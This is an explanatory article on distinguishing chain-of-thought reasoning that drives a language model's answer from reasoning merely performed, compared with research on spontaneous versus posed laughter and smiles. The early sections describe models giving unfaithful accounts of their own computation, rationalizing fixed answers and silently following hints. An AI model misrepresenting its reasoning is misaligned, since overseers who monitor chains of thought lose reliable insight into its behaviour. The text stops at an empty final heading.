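# Telling performed reasoning from reasoning that drives a model's behavior

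## What performed reasoning is, and why laughter and smiles are a test case

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before it gives an answer. Users read it to see how the model reached its answer, and developers read it to check whether a system is working safely. Both assume that the text affected the answer. Sometimes it did, and the model could not have answered without writing the steps. Performed reasoning is text that looks like working-out even though the model would have given the same answer without it, and it can be identical to reasoning that the model needed.

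People face a similar problem when they judge whether someone's laugh is spontaneous or put on to be polite. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well listeners, viewers and computers can tell the difference.

### How written text can change an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the question and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of processing layers. It then adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the stack again. A number the model has just written is therefore part of the input for what comes next, much as if the user had typed it.

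This matters because a model can perform only a limited number of sequential operations in one pass through the stack. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only upward through the stack. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only as a written token. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough series of dependent steps has to go through it, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

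Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. When the model needs to, we have some assurance that the text matters, although other relevant reasoning may still stay inside the model's layers. On easier tasks there is no such assurance. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer. Information can pass through the chain of thought, or it can bypass the chain of thought the model has written.

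### Correct, plausible, faithful, and needed for the answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give a small example that can distinguish four properties readers easily confuse. Someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the squares of the legs are 25 and 144, which add up to 169, so the hypotenuse is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

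The reasoning is *correct*, because each step follows. Anyone who can do the sum can confirm this without knowing anything about the model.

It is also *plausible*, meaning it convinces a reader. A plausible text can be wrong, since a reader who has forgotten the Pythagorean theorem might be just as convinced by a version with 14 in place of 13.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction that researchers still use between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. The triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is a common school example, and a model may have seen it many times in training. Suppose the model recalls the answer, 30, from memory and writes out the steps anyway. The text would be just as plausible as if the model had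 used those steps, but it would not be faithful, because it would not describe where the answer came from.

The last property is whether the answer *depends* on the text. A researcher can test this by changing the written 13 to 14 and letting the model continue. If the model now answers 31, it was using that step, and if it still answers 30, the number came from somewhere else. The researcher can also delete the steps and ask for an immediate answer, which tests whether the model needs its chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the chain constrains what follows. A model that could have produced 30 without the steps may still follow the altered text to 31.

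Dependence and faithfulness usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model might compute 13 internally, write it down, and then use only the internal value. The text is then accurate, but the answer doesn't depend on it. An answer could also depend on text that doesn't show the reader how the model reached it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could store information in written tokens with meanings no reader can decode, though they think current models mostly use words as people do.

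| What happens | Correct | Plausible | Faithful | Answer depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 13, then uses the written 13 to reach 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model goes through the same steps internally and also writes them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model recalls 30 and writes the steps anyway | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model writes 16 for the hypotenuse, then adds 13 and reaches 30 | No | To a hasty reader | No | Not on the 16 |
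| The model adds 5 + 12 + 13 wrongly on the page and answers 32 | No | To a hasty reader | Yes | Yes |

The top three rows have identical text. Barez and colleagues give the slip from 16 to 13 as an example of silent error correction, where a model writes a mistake and then continues as if it had written the right number.

Barez and colleagues would not accept the bottom row as it stands, because they count reasoning as faithful only if it is also procedurally correct. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness not to depend on correct answers, since an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Their convention is more useful here, because someone debugging the model needs to see a written error that actually led to the wrong answer.

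Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading. If they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation, so their judgments measure plausibility instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that relies on assumptions, and verdicts can vary across tasks and models. A yes-or-no verdict is also not always appropriate. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree. For example, the triangle text could be accurate about the squares and inaccurate about the final sum.

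### Performed reasoning without a performer's motive

Performed reasoning is text that appears to work out an answer but does not. "Performed" describes how the text relates to the computation, not an intent to deceive. Ordinary training is enough to explain such text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the training target for a chain of thought is the answer. A model can hit that target even if its account of its own processing is inaccurate.

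A model can give a false account of its reasoning without any motive to do so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. It found parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. When researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately. The model gave this explanation after the fact, not in a chain of thought, but a chain of thought can also differ from the computation behind an answer.

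In the plainest form of performed reasoning, the answer is already fixed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning and defines it as steps that rationalize a predetermined answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing steps without disclosing an answer it already holds with high confidence. They found much more of it on easy recall questions than on hard science questions. A model may also work out an answer over ten lines and then go on for another thirty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, label such late steps "confabulated", but they use the word only for the pattern in time, because the steps might have some function that their measurement misses.

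A chain of thought can also leave out a real cause. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning its source. The earlier steps may still be real work, so an omission can make a text unfaithful without making all of it a performance. Sometimes a model both starts from a fixed answer and leaves out where that answer came from. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem and found that it sometimes worked backwards, looking for steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

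The smallest unit of performed reasoning is the decorative step, a written step whose content has no effect on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* contrasts such steps in its title with steps the answer depends on, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures the difference with metrics such as necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. In one of its examples, GPT-5.4 classified the sentiment of a text in five steps with a necessity of 0%. Those steps may have been decorative, but five good reasons for the same conclusion would also score 0%, because each is dispensable as long as the others remain, so removing steps one at a time cannot distinguish a step that has no effect from one that is redundant.

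### Two routes to the same face

Experimenters who study human displays can control how a display comes about, which researchers who study models mostly cannot do. They can record one person laughing at a joke and another laughing on request. Because they know how each laugh was produced, they can label the recordings without relying on how they look or sound, then test whether judges can tell which is which. Displays set off by an event or feeling are called *spontaneous*, and those made on purpose are called *posed*, or "volitional" in much of the work on laughter.

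There is also a physical reason to expect posed and spontaneous smiles to differ. *Emotional facial palsy* (Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues, 2022) reviews patients who have lost one kind of smile and kept the other. Strokes that damage the brain's motor and premotor areas can leave a person unable to smile symmetrically on request but able to smile normally at a joke. Patients with emotional facial palsy can smile on request, but one side of the face stays weak when something is funny. A doctor can test for this by asking the patient to show their teeth and then telling a funny story.

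Either ability can fail while the other survives, so the two cannot rely on exactly the same nerve pathways. Miele and colleagues trace the fibres for spontaneous smiling from the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex down through the back of the upper brainstem, while the voluntary fibres run nearer the front. The two sets converge, perhaps in the lower pons, before they reach the muscles. Much of this evidence comes from reports on single patients or small groups, so the broad split is better supported than the exact course of the fibres.

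Accounts of laughter are similar. *Laughter and humor as complementary and alternative medicines for dementia patients* describes two "partially independent" systems: an involuntary one that includes the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the back of the brainstem, and a voluntary one that runs from the premotor cortex through the motor cortex to the front of the brainstem. In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies*, Bryant, Fessler and colleagues (2018) connect the involuntary system with the emotional calls of other social mammals and the voluntary one with speech, which lets people imitate laughs and many other sounds. They reasoned that listeners anywhere should be able to tell the two kinds of laugh apart, and the listeners they tested could, to a modest degree.

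The separation between the two pathways is less settled than some of this literature suggests. *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, a study of smiles, describes them as anatomically separate. *The amygdalo-motor pathways and the control of facial expressions* gives a more mixed picture, in which the deeper brain centres can produce ritualized displays but are hardly sufficient to direct an expression at a chosen person. A smile at a friend probably draws on both pathways.

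Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, question whether separate pathways produce visible signs. They find no strong support for the claim that certain facial muscles move only in real emotion, and they describe the timing differences as subtle and dependent on the emotion. Their doubt also seems logically sound, since two routes that end in the same muscles could produce the same movement. The anatomy is therefore a reason to look for a visible difference, but it doesn't prove that one exists. For language models even that reason is weaker, because a recalled answer and a worked-out one pass through the same layers.

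### Spontaneous, posed, genuine, felt

"Spontaneous" and "posed" describe how a display came about, while "felt" describes whether the person had the emotion. Zloteanu and Krumhuber report that some researchers use "genuine" as a synonym for "spontaneous", while others use it to describe the sender's intent, with "deceptive" as its opposite. Zloteanu and Krumhuber themselves define the judge's task as deciding whether an expression reflects what the person feels.

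A laugh can be partly deliberate even when the amusement is felt. For example, someone who finds a joke funny may laugh harder because friends are listening. That laugh is genuine if we judge it by whether it matches the feeling, but posed if we judge it by whether the person controlled it. The word "felt" is also ambiguous. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, distinguishes an emotional state, which drives behavior, from the conscious experience of it, and researchers who rely on self-reports learn only what people noticed and chose to mention.

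The labels in an experiment therefore record only the circumstances in which each laugh was produced. Bryant and colleagues took their spontaneous laughs from conversations between friends and their volitional ones from women who were told "now laugh". They described these to listeners as "real" and "fake" laughs. Some of the women may have found the instruction funny, so some of the "fake" laughs may have been real.

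Labels based on appearance are worse for this purpose. Suppose a researcher sorts smiles into genuine and posed by the Duchenne marker, a contraction of the muscle around the eye that many have taken as the sign of real enjoyment. A judge who looks for that contraction will score perfectly, even if every smile came from an actor. Zloteanu and Krumhuber make this criticism of much of the field. Researchers who study models can make the same mistake. If they label a chain of thought faithful because it reads well, and then test a detector against that label, they are testing how well it detects plausibility.

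### How to score a judge

Percent correct can be very misleading when it covers only one category. Suppose an invented listener hears 36 laughs, half spontaneous and half posed, as in the set Bryant and colleagues used, and says "fake" 30 times. The listener catches 17 of the 18 posed laughs, or 94%. Reported alone, that figure would make the listener look very good at detecting posed laughs. But the listener recognizes only 5 of the 18 spontaneous laughs, or 28%, and someone who said "fake" every time without listening would catch all the posed ones.

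Response bias is the habit of giving one answer more often regardless of the evidence, and it is common among human judges. In the study by Bryant and colleagues, some groups of listeners leaned toward answering "fake" and others toward "real". Zloteanu and Krumhuber warn that people tend to assume expressions are genuine, which inflates their accuracy scores even when they have no skill at detecting fakes.

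*Balanced accuracy* deals with part of this. It is the average of the percentages correct in the two categories:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of posed laughs called fake + share of spontaneous laughs called real)

The suspicious listener gets 61%, and the one who always says "fake" gets 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy equals overall percent correct when the categories are the same size, but the two can differ when the sizes are unequal. With 90 posed laughs and 10 spontaneous ones, always saying "fake" is 90% correct overall but still has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Bryant and colleagues trained a statistical model on the sound of the laughs, and it correctly classified 79.61% of one category and 74.33% of the other, for a balanced accuracy of 76.97%.

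Balanced accuracy does not remove response bias altogether. An unbiased listener who got 11 of 18 right in each category would also score 61%, even though the suspicious listener hears the difference better and loses accuracy by setting the threshold between the categories badly. A standard signal-detection calculation, which estimates how well someone hears the difference separately from where they set that threshold, gives the suspicious listener about 1.0 and the unbiased listener about 0.6, where 0 is guessing.

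*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cutoff. It applies to judges or detectors that give graded scores, and it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector rates three spontaneous laughs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for realness, and three posed ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The spontaneous laugh scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

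Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, but it does change the decisions. If the detector classifies a laugh as spontaneous only when its score is above 0.8, it correctly identifies one of the three spontaneous laughs and all three posed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. With a threshold of 0.35, it correctly identifies all three spontaneous laughs and two of the posed ones, which raises balanced accuracy to 83%. A good AUROC means that a useful threshold may exist. Someone who has to accept or reject a particular laugh or chain of thought still has to find that threshold, and one that works on one set of examples may not work on another.

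## Telling spontaneous laughter from laughter on request

People can hear the difference between a spontaneous laugh and one made on request, but they make many mistakes. In the broadest test so far, Bryant and colleagues played 36 laughs to 884 people in 21 societies, from large industrial countries to Shuar villages in Ecuador. Listeners were right 64% of the time.

### One set of laughs, 21 societies

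The laughs came from young American women, and *The animal nature of spontaneous human laughter* (Bryant and Aktipis, 2014) had already used them. To record the 18 spontaneous laughs, the researchers invited friends to talk about bad roommates or anything else they liked. The other 18 women were reading sentences aloud for a different project when an assistant told them to "now laugh", without giving a reason. The two sets of laughs were similar in length, and the researchers evened out their loudness.

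Each listener learned how the two kinds of laugh were produced, did one practice trial, and then judged all 36 laughs in random order as "real" or "fake". Listeners in every society did better than chance, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 69% across societies. They recognized spontaneous laughs and laughs on request at similar rates.

Accuracy depended far more on the laugh than on the listener. In the statistical model that Bryant and colleagues fitted, a listener one standard deviation better than average would judge a typical laugh correctly about 69% of the time, and a listener one standard deviation worse than average about 61%. For a typical listener, accuracy would be about 87% on a laugh one standard deviation easier than average and about 35% on one that much harder. Because the laughs varied so much, a different set of 36 could have produced a noticeably different average accuracy.

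Listeners in small-scale societies were biased toward answering "fake", which made them more accurate on the requested laughs and less accurate on the conversational ones. Listeners in industrialized societies leaned toward "real". Bryant and Bainbridge (2022), in *Laughter and culture*, suggest that people who deal with the same few neighbours all their lives may be more sensitive to polite, deliberate laughter, and that American students may simply sound fake to them. They add that nobody can know what caused the difference.

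Bryant and Bainbridge also raise a doubt about the labels. Friends often laugh deliberately in conversation, for example to show agreement, and most of their laughs may even be deliberate. Several of the 18 "spontaneous" laughs may therefore have been deliberate too. If six were, a listener who could tell the two kinds apart perfectly would call those six "fake", be marked wrong on them, and score 83%. The villagers who said "fake" so often may have been more accurate than their scores suggest. Mislabelled laughs make the two categories harder to separate, so they don't undermine the finding that people hear some difference, but they do make 64% a poor measure of how well people hear it.

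### What listeners went by, and what separated the laughs

Bryant and colleagues then measured acoustic features of each laugh and built two statistical models, one to predict how many listeners would call a laugh real and one to predict whether it was actually spontaneous. For each model, an algorithm selected a handful of useful features, and the researchers tested the result on laughs they had held back.

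Three features predicted the listeners' judgments:

- *Variation in loudness* is how much the volume rises and falls within the laugh, relative to its average.
- *Pitch* is how high the voice sounds, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate.
- *Harmonics-to-noise ratio* compares the clear, tonal part of a sound with the breathy or rough part. A steady sung vowel has a high ratio and a wheeze has a low one. The judgments depended on how much this ratio varied during the laugh.

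Laughs with bigger swings in loudness, a higher pitch and a steadier harmonics-to-noise ratio were more likely to sound real.

A different feature, the rate of unvoiced gaps, best predicted which laughs *were* spontaneous. In "ha ha ha", the vocal folds vibrate during each vowel and stop during the breath in between. Bryant and Aktipis calculate the rate by dividing the average length of a gap by the average time per "ha". A laugh of four "ha"s that lasts 880 milliseconds takes 220 milliseconds per "ha", so if its gaps average 90 milliseconds, the rate is 90/220, or about 0.41. The spontaneous laughs averaged 0.42 and the requested ones 0.28. Bryant and Aktipis suspected that the system people use for speech cannot switch the voice on and off as fast as spontaneous laughter does, which would make this feature hard to fake.

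| What the model predicts | Features | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How many listeners call the laugh real | Variation in loudness, average pitch, variation in harmonics-to-noise ratio | Explains 64% of the variation (56 to 70) |
| Whether the laugh is spontaneous | Rate of unvoiced gaps, median and spread of harmonics-to-noise ratio | 77% correct (64 to 86) |
| Whether the laugh is spontaneous, using only the listeners' features | Same as in the top row | 64% correct (56 to 75) |

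The bottom row is the most informative. When Bryant and colleagues used the features listeners relied on to classify the laughs as spontaneous or produced on request, they got 64% right, almost exactly the listeners' own score. It seems that listeners used about all the information in those cues, and that the recordings contained better evidence that they used poorly or not at all. People in very different societies can therefore agree on what a real laugh sounds like while relying on mediocre evidence.

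The difference between the two sets of cues is less certain than it looks in the table. With 36 laughs, the difference between 77% and 64% is four or five laughs, and the intervals overlap. The model was also trained on laughs labeled by origin, whereas listeners had only a practice trial. An algorithm that keeps a few features will often drop one that overlaps with another, so listeners may have used unvoiced gaps even though these are missing from the top row. Bryant and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners more often judged a laugh real when more of it was unvoiced.

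An experiment by Bryant and Aktipis gives more direct evidence that a cue can change listeners' judgments regardless of why a woman laughed. They sped up every laugh, shortening it by a third without changing its pitch. Listeners then judged both spontaneous and requested laughs as more real, which made them more accurate about the spontaneous laughs and less accurate about the requested ones.

Variation in loudness may even have misled listeners. Those in the 21 societies took greater variation as a sign that a laugh was real, but Bryant and Aktipis found more variation in requested laughs, with a standard deviation of 9.9 decibels against 7.6 in spontaneous ones. The two studies calculated variation differently, so these results don't establish that the listeners were wrong.

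### Different women, different microphones

No woman appears in both halves of this set of laughs, which is its biggest weakness. The researchers recorded the spontaneous laughs among friends at Santa Cruz in 2002 and the requested laughs in Los Angeles, with different types of microphones and recorders. Any difference between the two groups of women, the two rooms or the two sets of equipment could therefore be mistaken for a difference between spontaneous and requested laughter.

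Bryant and Aktipis left overall loudness out of their analysis because it depends on the equipment. The harmonics-to-noise ratio probably has the same problem, since a noisy room or microphone adds noise to any voice, and two of the three features in the 77% model come from that ratio. Equipment should have less effect on the rate of unvoiced gaps, which depends on timing. But if the 18 friends happened to be women who always leave long gaps when they laugh, the model would be detecting that habit rather than spontaneity.

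People also rarely laugh because a stranger tells them to outside a laboratory. Bryant and colleagues accept that they may have exaggerated the difference between the categories by using laughs with no social purpose. A polite laugh at a colleague's joke could be much harder to tell from a spontaneous one.

### The same people laughing both ways

Lavan, Scott and McGettigan (2015), in *Laugh like you mean it*, avoided comparing different speakers by recording both kinds of laugh from the same nine women in the same soundproof chamber. Each woman first laughed on request, as naturally as she could, and then watched or listened to clips that she found funny. The requested laughs came first so that real amusement would not carry over into them.

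They then selected their clips in a way that makes the accuracy figures hard to compare with those of Bryant and colleagues. Eight pilot listeners sorted 480 clips into "real" and "posed", and the researchers kept 72 that at least seven of the eight had sorted correctly. On average, the pilot listeners had recognized 94% of the spontaneous laughs in this set and 97% of the requested ones. Nineteen new listeners heard the same clips and recognized 69% and 75%.

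The pilot scores were so much higher partly because some laughs passed the pilot test by luck. Suppose 70% of all listeners would judge a particular laugh correctly. There is about a 26% chance that at least seven of eight pilot listeners would get it right, which would put it in the final set with a pilot score of 88% or 100%. On average, only about 70% of new listeners would judge it correctly. One spontaneous laugh that had passed the pilot test sounded real to only 11% of the new listeners.

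Selection can also raise the accuracy of the new listeners, because it removes the laughs that people find difficult to judge. Lavan and colleagues dropped one of the nine women because her spontaneous laughs did not reliably sound real to the pilot listeners. Starting with clear examples made sense for their purpose, which was to relate the sound of a laugh to how people rated it. But it makes the recordings less suitable for estimating how well people detect posed laughter, because it excludes the kind of person whom listeners misjudge.

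Kamiloğlu, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Perception of group membership from spontaneous and volitional laughter*, selected recordings even more strictly. They recorded 795 laughs from six Dutch and six Japanese speakers, who watched funny videos of their choice and also laughed politely at bad jokes, which is closer to everyday posed laughter than laughing on command. The experiment had to be short because it would run in science museums, so the researchers kept only the 16 laughs (2%) that pilot listeners had told apart best and found most authentic. From this selected set, 404 museum visitors recognized 76% of the spontaneous laughs and 73% of the polite ones.

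Bryant and Aktipis, by contrast, chose their laughs by properties they could count or check, such as having between two and ten calls and no overlapping speech. Because the laughs didn't have to convince anyone to be included, 64% is probably a better guide to how people would do with ordinary clips than the figures above 70%, despite the set's other weaknesses.

Anikin and Lima (2018) report a similar number in *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations*. They played 139 authentic and 139 acted sounds, expressing eight emotions, to 154 listeners, who were right 65% of the time. Amusement was among the emotions for which authentic and acted sounds differed least, so the average may overstate how well people judge laughter. Krepsz, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *'Should we laugh?'*, report from the same study that listeners judged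 67% of the authentic laughs to be authentic, but that figure leaves out the acted laughs.

### Features that recur and features that conflict

In three studies, researchers controlled, at least approximately, the origin of the laughs they compared. The table describes the spontaneous laughs relative to the requested or polite ones.

| Feature | Bryant and Aktipis | Lavan and colleagues | Kamiloğlu and colleagues |
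|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About the same | 3.2 against 1.6 seconds | Longer |
| Average pitch | 343 against 295 Hz | 453 against 289 Hz | Higher |
| Unvoiced portion | Gap rate of 0.42 against 0.28 | About 72% against 50% of the laugh | Higher gap rate |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | No measurement | No clear difference | Lower |
| Variation in loudness | Less | No measurement | Less |

Pitch and voicing differed most consistently. In all three studies, spontaneous laughs were higher in pitch and contained proportionally less voiced sound. The same people produced both kinds of laugh in two of the studies, so the gap rate that Bryant and Aktipis found is unlikely to have come only from recording different women for each kind. But those two studies used clips that had already sounded right to pilot listeners. If people expect real laughs to be high and breathy, this selection will keep high,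 breathy spontaneous laughs and discard low, clear ones. Some of the difference in the last two columns could therefore reflect the pilot listeners' expectations.

Pinheiro, Anikin and Conde found that listeners judged laughs to be more authentic when the laughs had a high pitch, less voicing and more spectral variability (more change in the balance of high and low frequencies). Listeners therefore probably expect spontaneous laughter to sound something like this.

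Length separates spontaneous from requested laughter well when researchers let it vary, but it depends heavily on the procedure. A funny video can keep someone laughing for a long time, while someone asked to laugh has little reason to continue. Lavan and colleagues had to join pairs of short requested laughs to make eight of their clips. Length is also easy to fake, since anyone who wants to sound amused can keep laughing.

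The evidence on noise and loudness is less consistent. Anikin and Lima found that authentic sounds across emotions had lower harmonicity, meaning a larger share of noise, and Kamiloğlu and colleagues found the same for laughter. Lavan and colleagues found no clear difference in harmonicity between spontaneous and requested laughs, but the noisier requested laughs sounded more authentic to listeners. They also inferred from the lower average volume of spontaneous laughs that loudness changed more during them, which conflicts with the other two studies. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, because spontaneous laughs contain more wheezes and gasps, which confuse software that looks for a regular vibration.

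All of these features may be signs of intensity. Someone who is laughing hard has a higher, rougher voice and runs out of breath. Lavan and colleagues describe their comparison as one between intense spontaneous laughter and mild requested laughter, and listeners rated the spontaneous laughs as much more exciting and intense (4.3 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale). Within each category, the laughs that seemed more intense also seemed more authentic. So we can't tell from this experiment whether people would still hear a difference between a quiet spontaneous laugh and a quiet polite one.

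Anikin (2020), in *Human nonverbal vocalizations*, found the same habit more generally. Listeners took high-pitched, noisy and unpredictable sounds as authentic, possibly because such sounds seem hard to produce at will. Performers who are good enough can still fool them. In a study of screams that Anikin cites, listeners could not tell performances, mostly by professional actors, from relatively spontaneous screams. The habit also misleads listeners when amusement is mild, because a small spontaneous laugh lacks the signs they look for.

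Even these features leave much unexplained. The usual measurements, such as average pitch and length, accounted for 38% of the variation in how authentic the requested laughs seemed in Lavan and colleagues' study. They accounted for only 8% for the spontaneous laughs, which was not statistically significant, even though people disagreed widely about which of those laughs sounded real.

### When listeners' opinion supplies the labels

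Researchers usually cannot know whether a laugh in ordinary conversation was deliberate. Some have asked people to judge and used the majority opinion as the label.

Shochi, Guerry and colleagues (2018), in *Vocal aspect of social laughter during virtual interaction*, recorded Japanese and French students playing a virtual reality game together. Seven experimenters labelled 254 laughs as spontaneous or social, and the researchers kept 27 of each kind whose label more than 70% of the experimenters agreed on. New listeners in France and Japan, who could also answer "I don't know", chose the experimenters' label for 69% to 72% of the laughs. These percentages measure agreement with the seven experimenters, unlike the similar accuracy figures from the other experiments.

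Shochi and colleagues found that the laughs labelled spontaneous were longer and contained more voiced sound in total. This is consistent with the finding that a smaller share of a spontaneous laugh is voiced, because a laugh twice as long can still contain more voiced sound.

Krepsz and colleagues were more explicit about what their labels meant. They took 49 laughs by 27 women from three-way conversations in Hungarian and asked 170 people whether each was voluntary or involuntary, with no correct answer to check the responses against. At least two-thirds of people agreed on only 45% of the laughs, and at least 80% agreed on only 10%, or about five laughs. The laughs that people called involuntary lasted over 900 milliseconds, compared with 520 for those they called voluntary, and had a higher and more variable pitch.

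They then trained a classifier to reproduce the majority opinion, using only the laughs that had reached two-thirds agreement. It matched that opinion 66% of the time on average. The average rose to 73% when they added 159 unlabelled laughs, which an algorithm labelled by their similarity to the labelled ones. These averages come from 200 repetitions with different splits of the data, and individual scores ranged from 43% to 100%. Such a wide range is unsurprising because the individual scores reported are all multiples of one seventh, which is consistent with a test set of only seven laughs.

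Krepsz and colleagues also describe an earlier classifier by Tanaka and Campbell (2014). Twenty observers labeled each laugh as polite or genuinely mirthful by majority vote, and the classifier matched those labels more than 70% of the time.

A classifier of this kind can show that people's opinions follow regular patterns in the sound and help identify those patterns. It could also help someone design an animated character whose laugh has to seem sincere. But it cannot show that the opinions are right, just as labels based on the Duchenne marker cannot show who is really enjoying themselves. If everyone wrongly believed that high-pitched laughs were involuntary, a classifier could score close to 100% using pitch alone.

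Krepsz and colleagues present their acoustic results as a description of what listeners imagine a typical voluntary or involuntary laugh to be. They also write that the classifier supports the validity of the listeners' judgments, but it supports only their consistency. Testing validity requires knowing whether each laugh was actually voluntary. Bryant and colleagues had that information, and they found that the features behind people's judgments identified the true category only 64% of the time.

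### Whether seeing the laugh helps

Shochi and colleagues also showed their clips with video to new groups of viewers. French viewers chose the expected label for 62% of the spontaneous laughs, compared with 69% for French listeners who had only the sound. The two groups did about equally well on the social laughs. The video may have distracted the viewers. Another possible explanation is that the experimenters had labeled the clips by ear, so if a face revealed that a spontaneous-sounding laugh was merely polite, a viewer who noticed would choose a label that counted as wrong.

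In *Increased Discriminability of Authenticity from Multimodal Laughter is Driven by Auditory Information*, Lavan and McGettigan used laughs that were spontaneous or volitional by design. In a pilot study, people rated the spontaneous laughs as more authentic from sound alone, silent video, and both together. Combining sound and video made the two kinds of laugh easier to tell apart, mostly because of the sound.

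## Smiles and the eye-muscle marker

Nobody has found a single feature that reliably identifies a spontaneous laugh. For smiles, the proposed marker is a contraction of the muscle around the eye. Experiments have found that most people can make this contraction on purpose, and that it is common even in smiles by people who report no positive feeling. Before these experiments, many psychologists thought the marker was reliable, and a cover story from the Association for Psychological Science reported that most psychologists considered smiles with this contraction the only indicator of true enjoyment.

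### The two muscles

Every smile involves the zygomatic major, a cheek muscle that pulls up the corner of the mouth. A second muscle, the orbicularis oculi, encircles the eye. When its outer part contracts, the cheek rises, the eye narrows and crow's feet appear at the outer corner. This contraction is the Duchenne marker, and a smile that includes it is a Duchenne smile. The French anatomist Duchenne, who used electric currents to contract facial muscles separately, wrote in 1862 that the eye muscle contracts when people smile from enjoyment but not when they pose a smile.

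Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen revived the idea in 1982 but counted only the outer part of the eye muscle. Ekman's research had suggested that most people can deliberately contract the inner part but not the outer part, as Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) explain in *Behavioral Markers and Recognizability of the Smile of Enjoyment*. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that only about 20% of people can control the outer part. If amusement contracts a muscle that most people can't contract deliberately, that muscle should be a much better sign of amusement than the mouth, which almost anyone can move at will. The idea also fits the patients who lose one kind of smile and keep the other.

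### What the early experiments measured

Working with Friesen and O'Sullivan, Ekman (1988) compared an honest interview, in which people described positive feelings, with a deceptive one, in which they claimed to be enjoying themselves while feeling strongly negative. People smiled about as much in both, but the eye-muscle marker was more common in the honest interview. Ekman calls the deceptive smiles masking smiles because they hide a negative emotion. He did not study "phony" smiles, which people make when they feel little emotion, and many polite smiles are probably phony in this sense.

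In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen recorded the faces and brain activity of people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films. Unlike other smiles, they were also associated with reports of positive emotion and with differences in activity between the two sides of the brain. According to Frank and colleagues, the total number of smiles was unrelated to how much people said they enjoyed the films, so counting smiles without looking at the eyes would have missed the connection.

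These results describe averages. The marker can be more common during enjoyment but still be a poor guide to any particular smile if it also often appears without enjoyment.

Frank and colleagues then asked whether Duchenne smiles differed from others in a second way, and whether untrained people could recognize them. They took one smile with the marker and one without from each of 44 women who had watched films meant to be enjoyable. The two kinds had similar average lengths, but the Duchenne smiles varied less. Among women who talked to an interviewer during the films, the standard deviation was about 1.4 seconds for Duchenne smiles and 2.7 seconds for the others.

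The recognition test used 20 of these pairs, chosen because both smiles pulled equally hard on the mouth. Forty students saw one smile from each woman and judged whether it showed enjoyment or was just social. They were right 56% of the time. Another 40 saw both of a woman's smiles and picked the one that showed enjoyment. They were right 74% of the time.

Choosing between two smiles is easier than judging one, even if the viewer is no better at telling smiles apart. But in the standard signal-detection model, this would raise an unbiased judge's score only from 56% on single smiles to about 58% on pairs. The rest of the improvement probably came from seeing the same face twice. Some people always have wrinkles or bags under their eyes, which a viewer can mistake for the marker until they see the same person smile without it.

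The other results also suggest that viewers were using the eyes. Students who said they had looked there were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.22. In the paired test, accuracy was 78% for very slight smiles and 68% for moderate ones, because a strong pull on the mouth pushes up the cheeks and creates wrinkles of its own. Viewers were less accurate on pairs in which one smile was unusually long or short.

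But the experiment counted an answer as right if it picked the smile with the marker. Frank and colleagues defined an enjoyment smile as one that combined the two muscle movements, citing earlier evidence that such smiles accompany enjoyment. Every smile came from someone watching a film meant to be enjoyable, so some of the "social" smiles may have been amused. The 56% and 74% therefore measure how well people notice a muscle contraction, not how well they recognize enjoyment.

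### Making the marker on purpose

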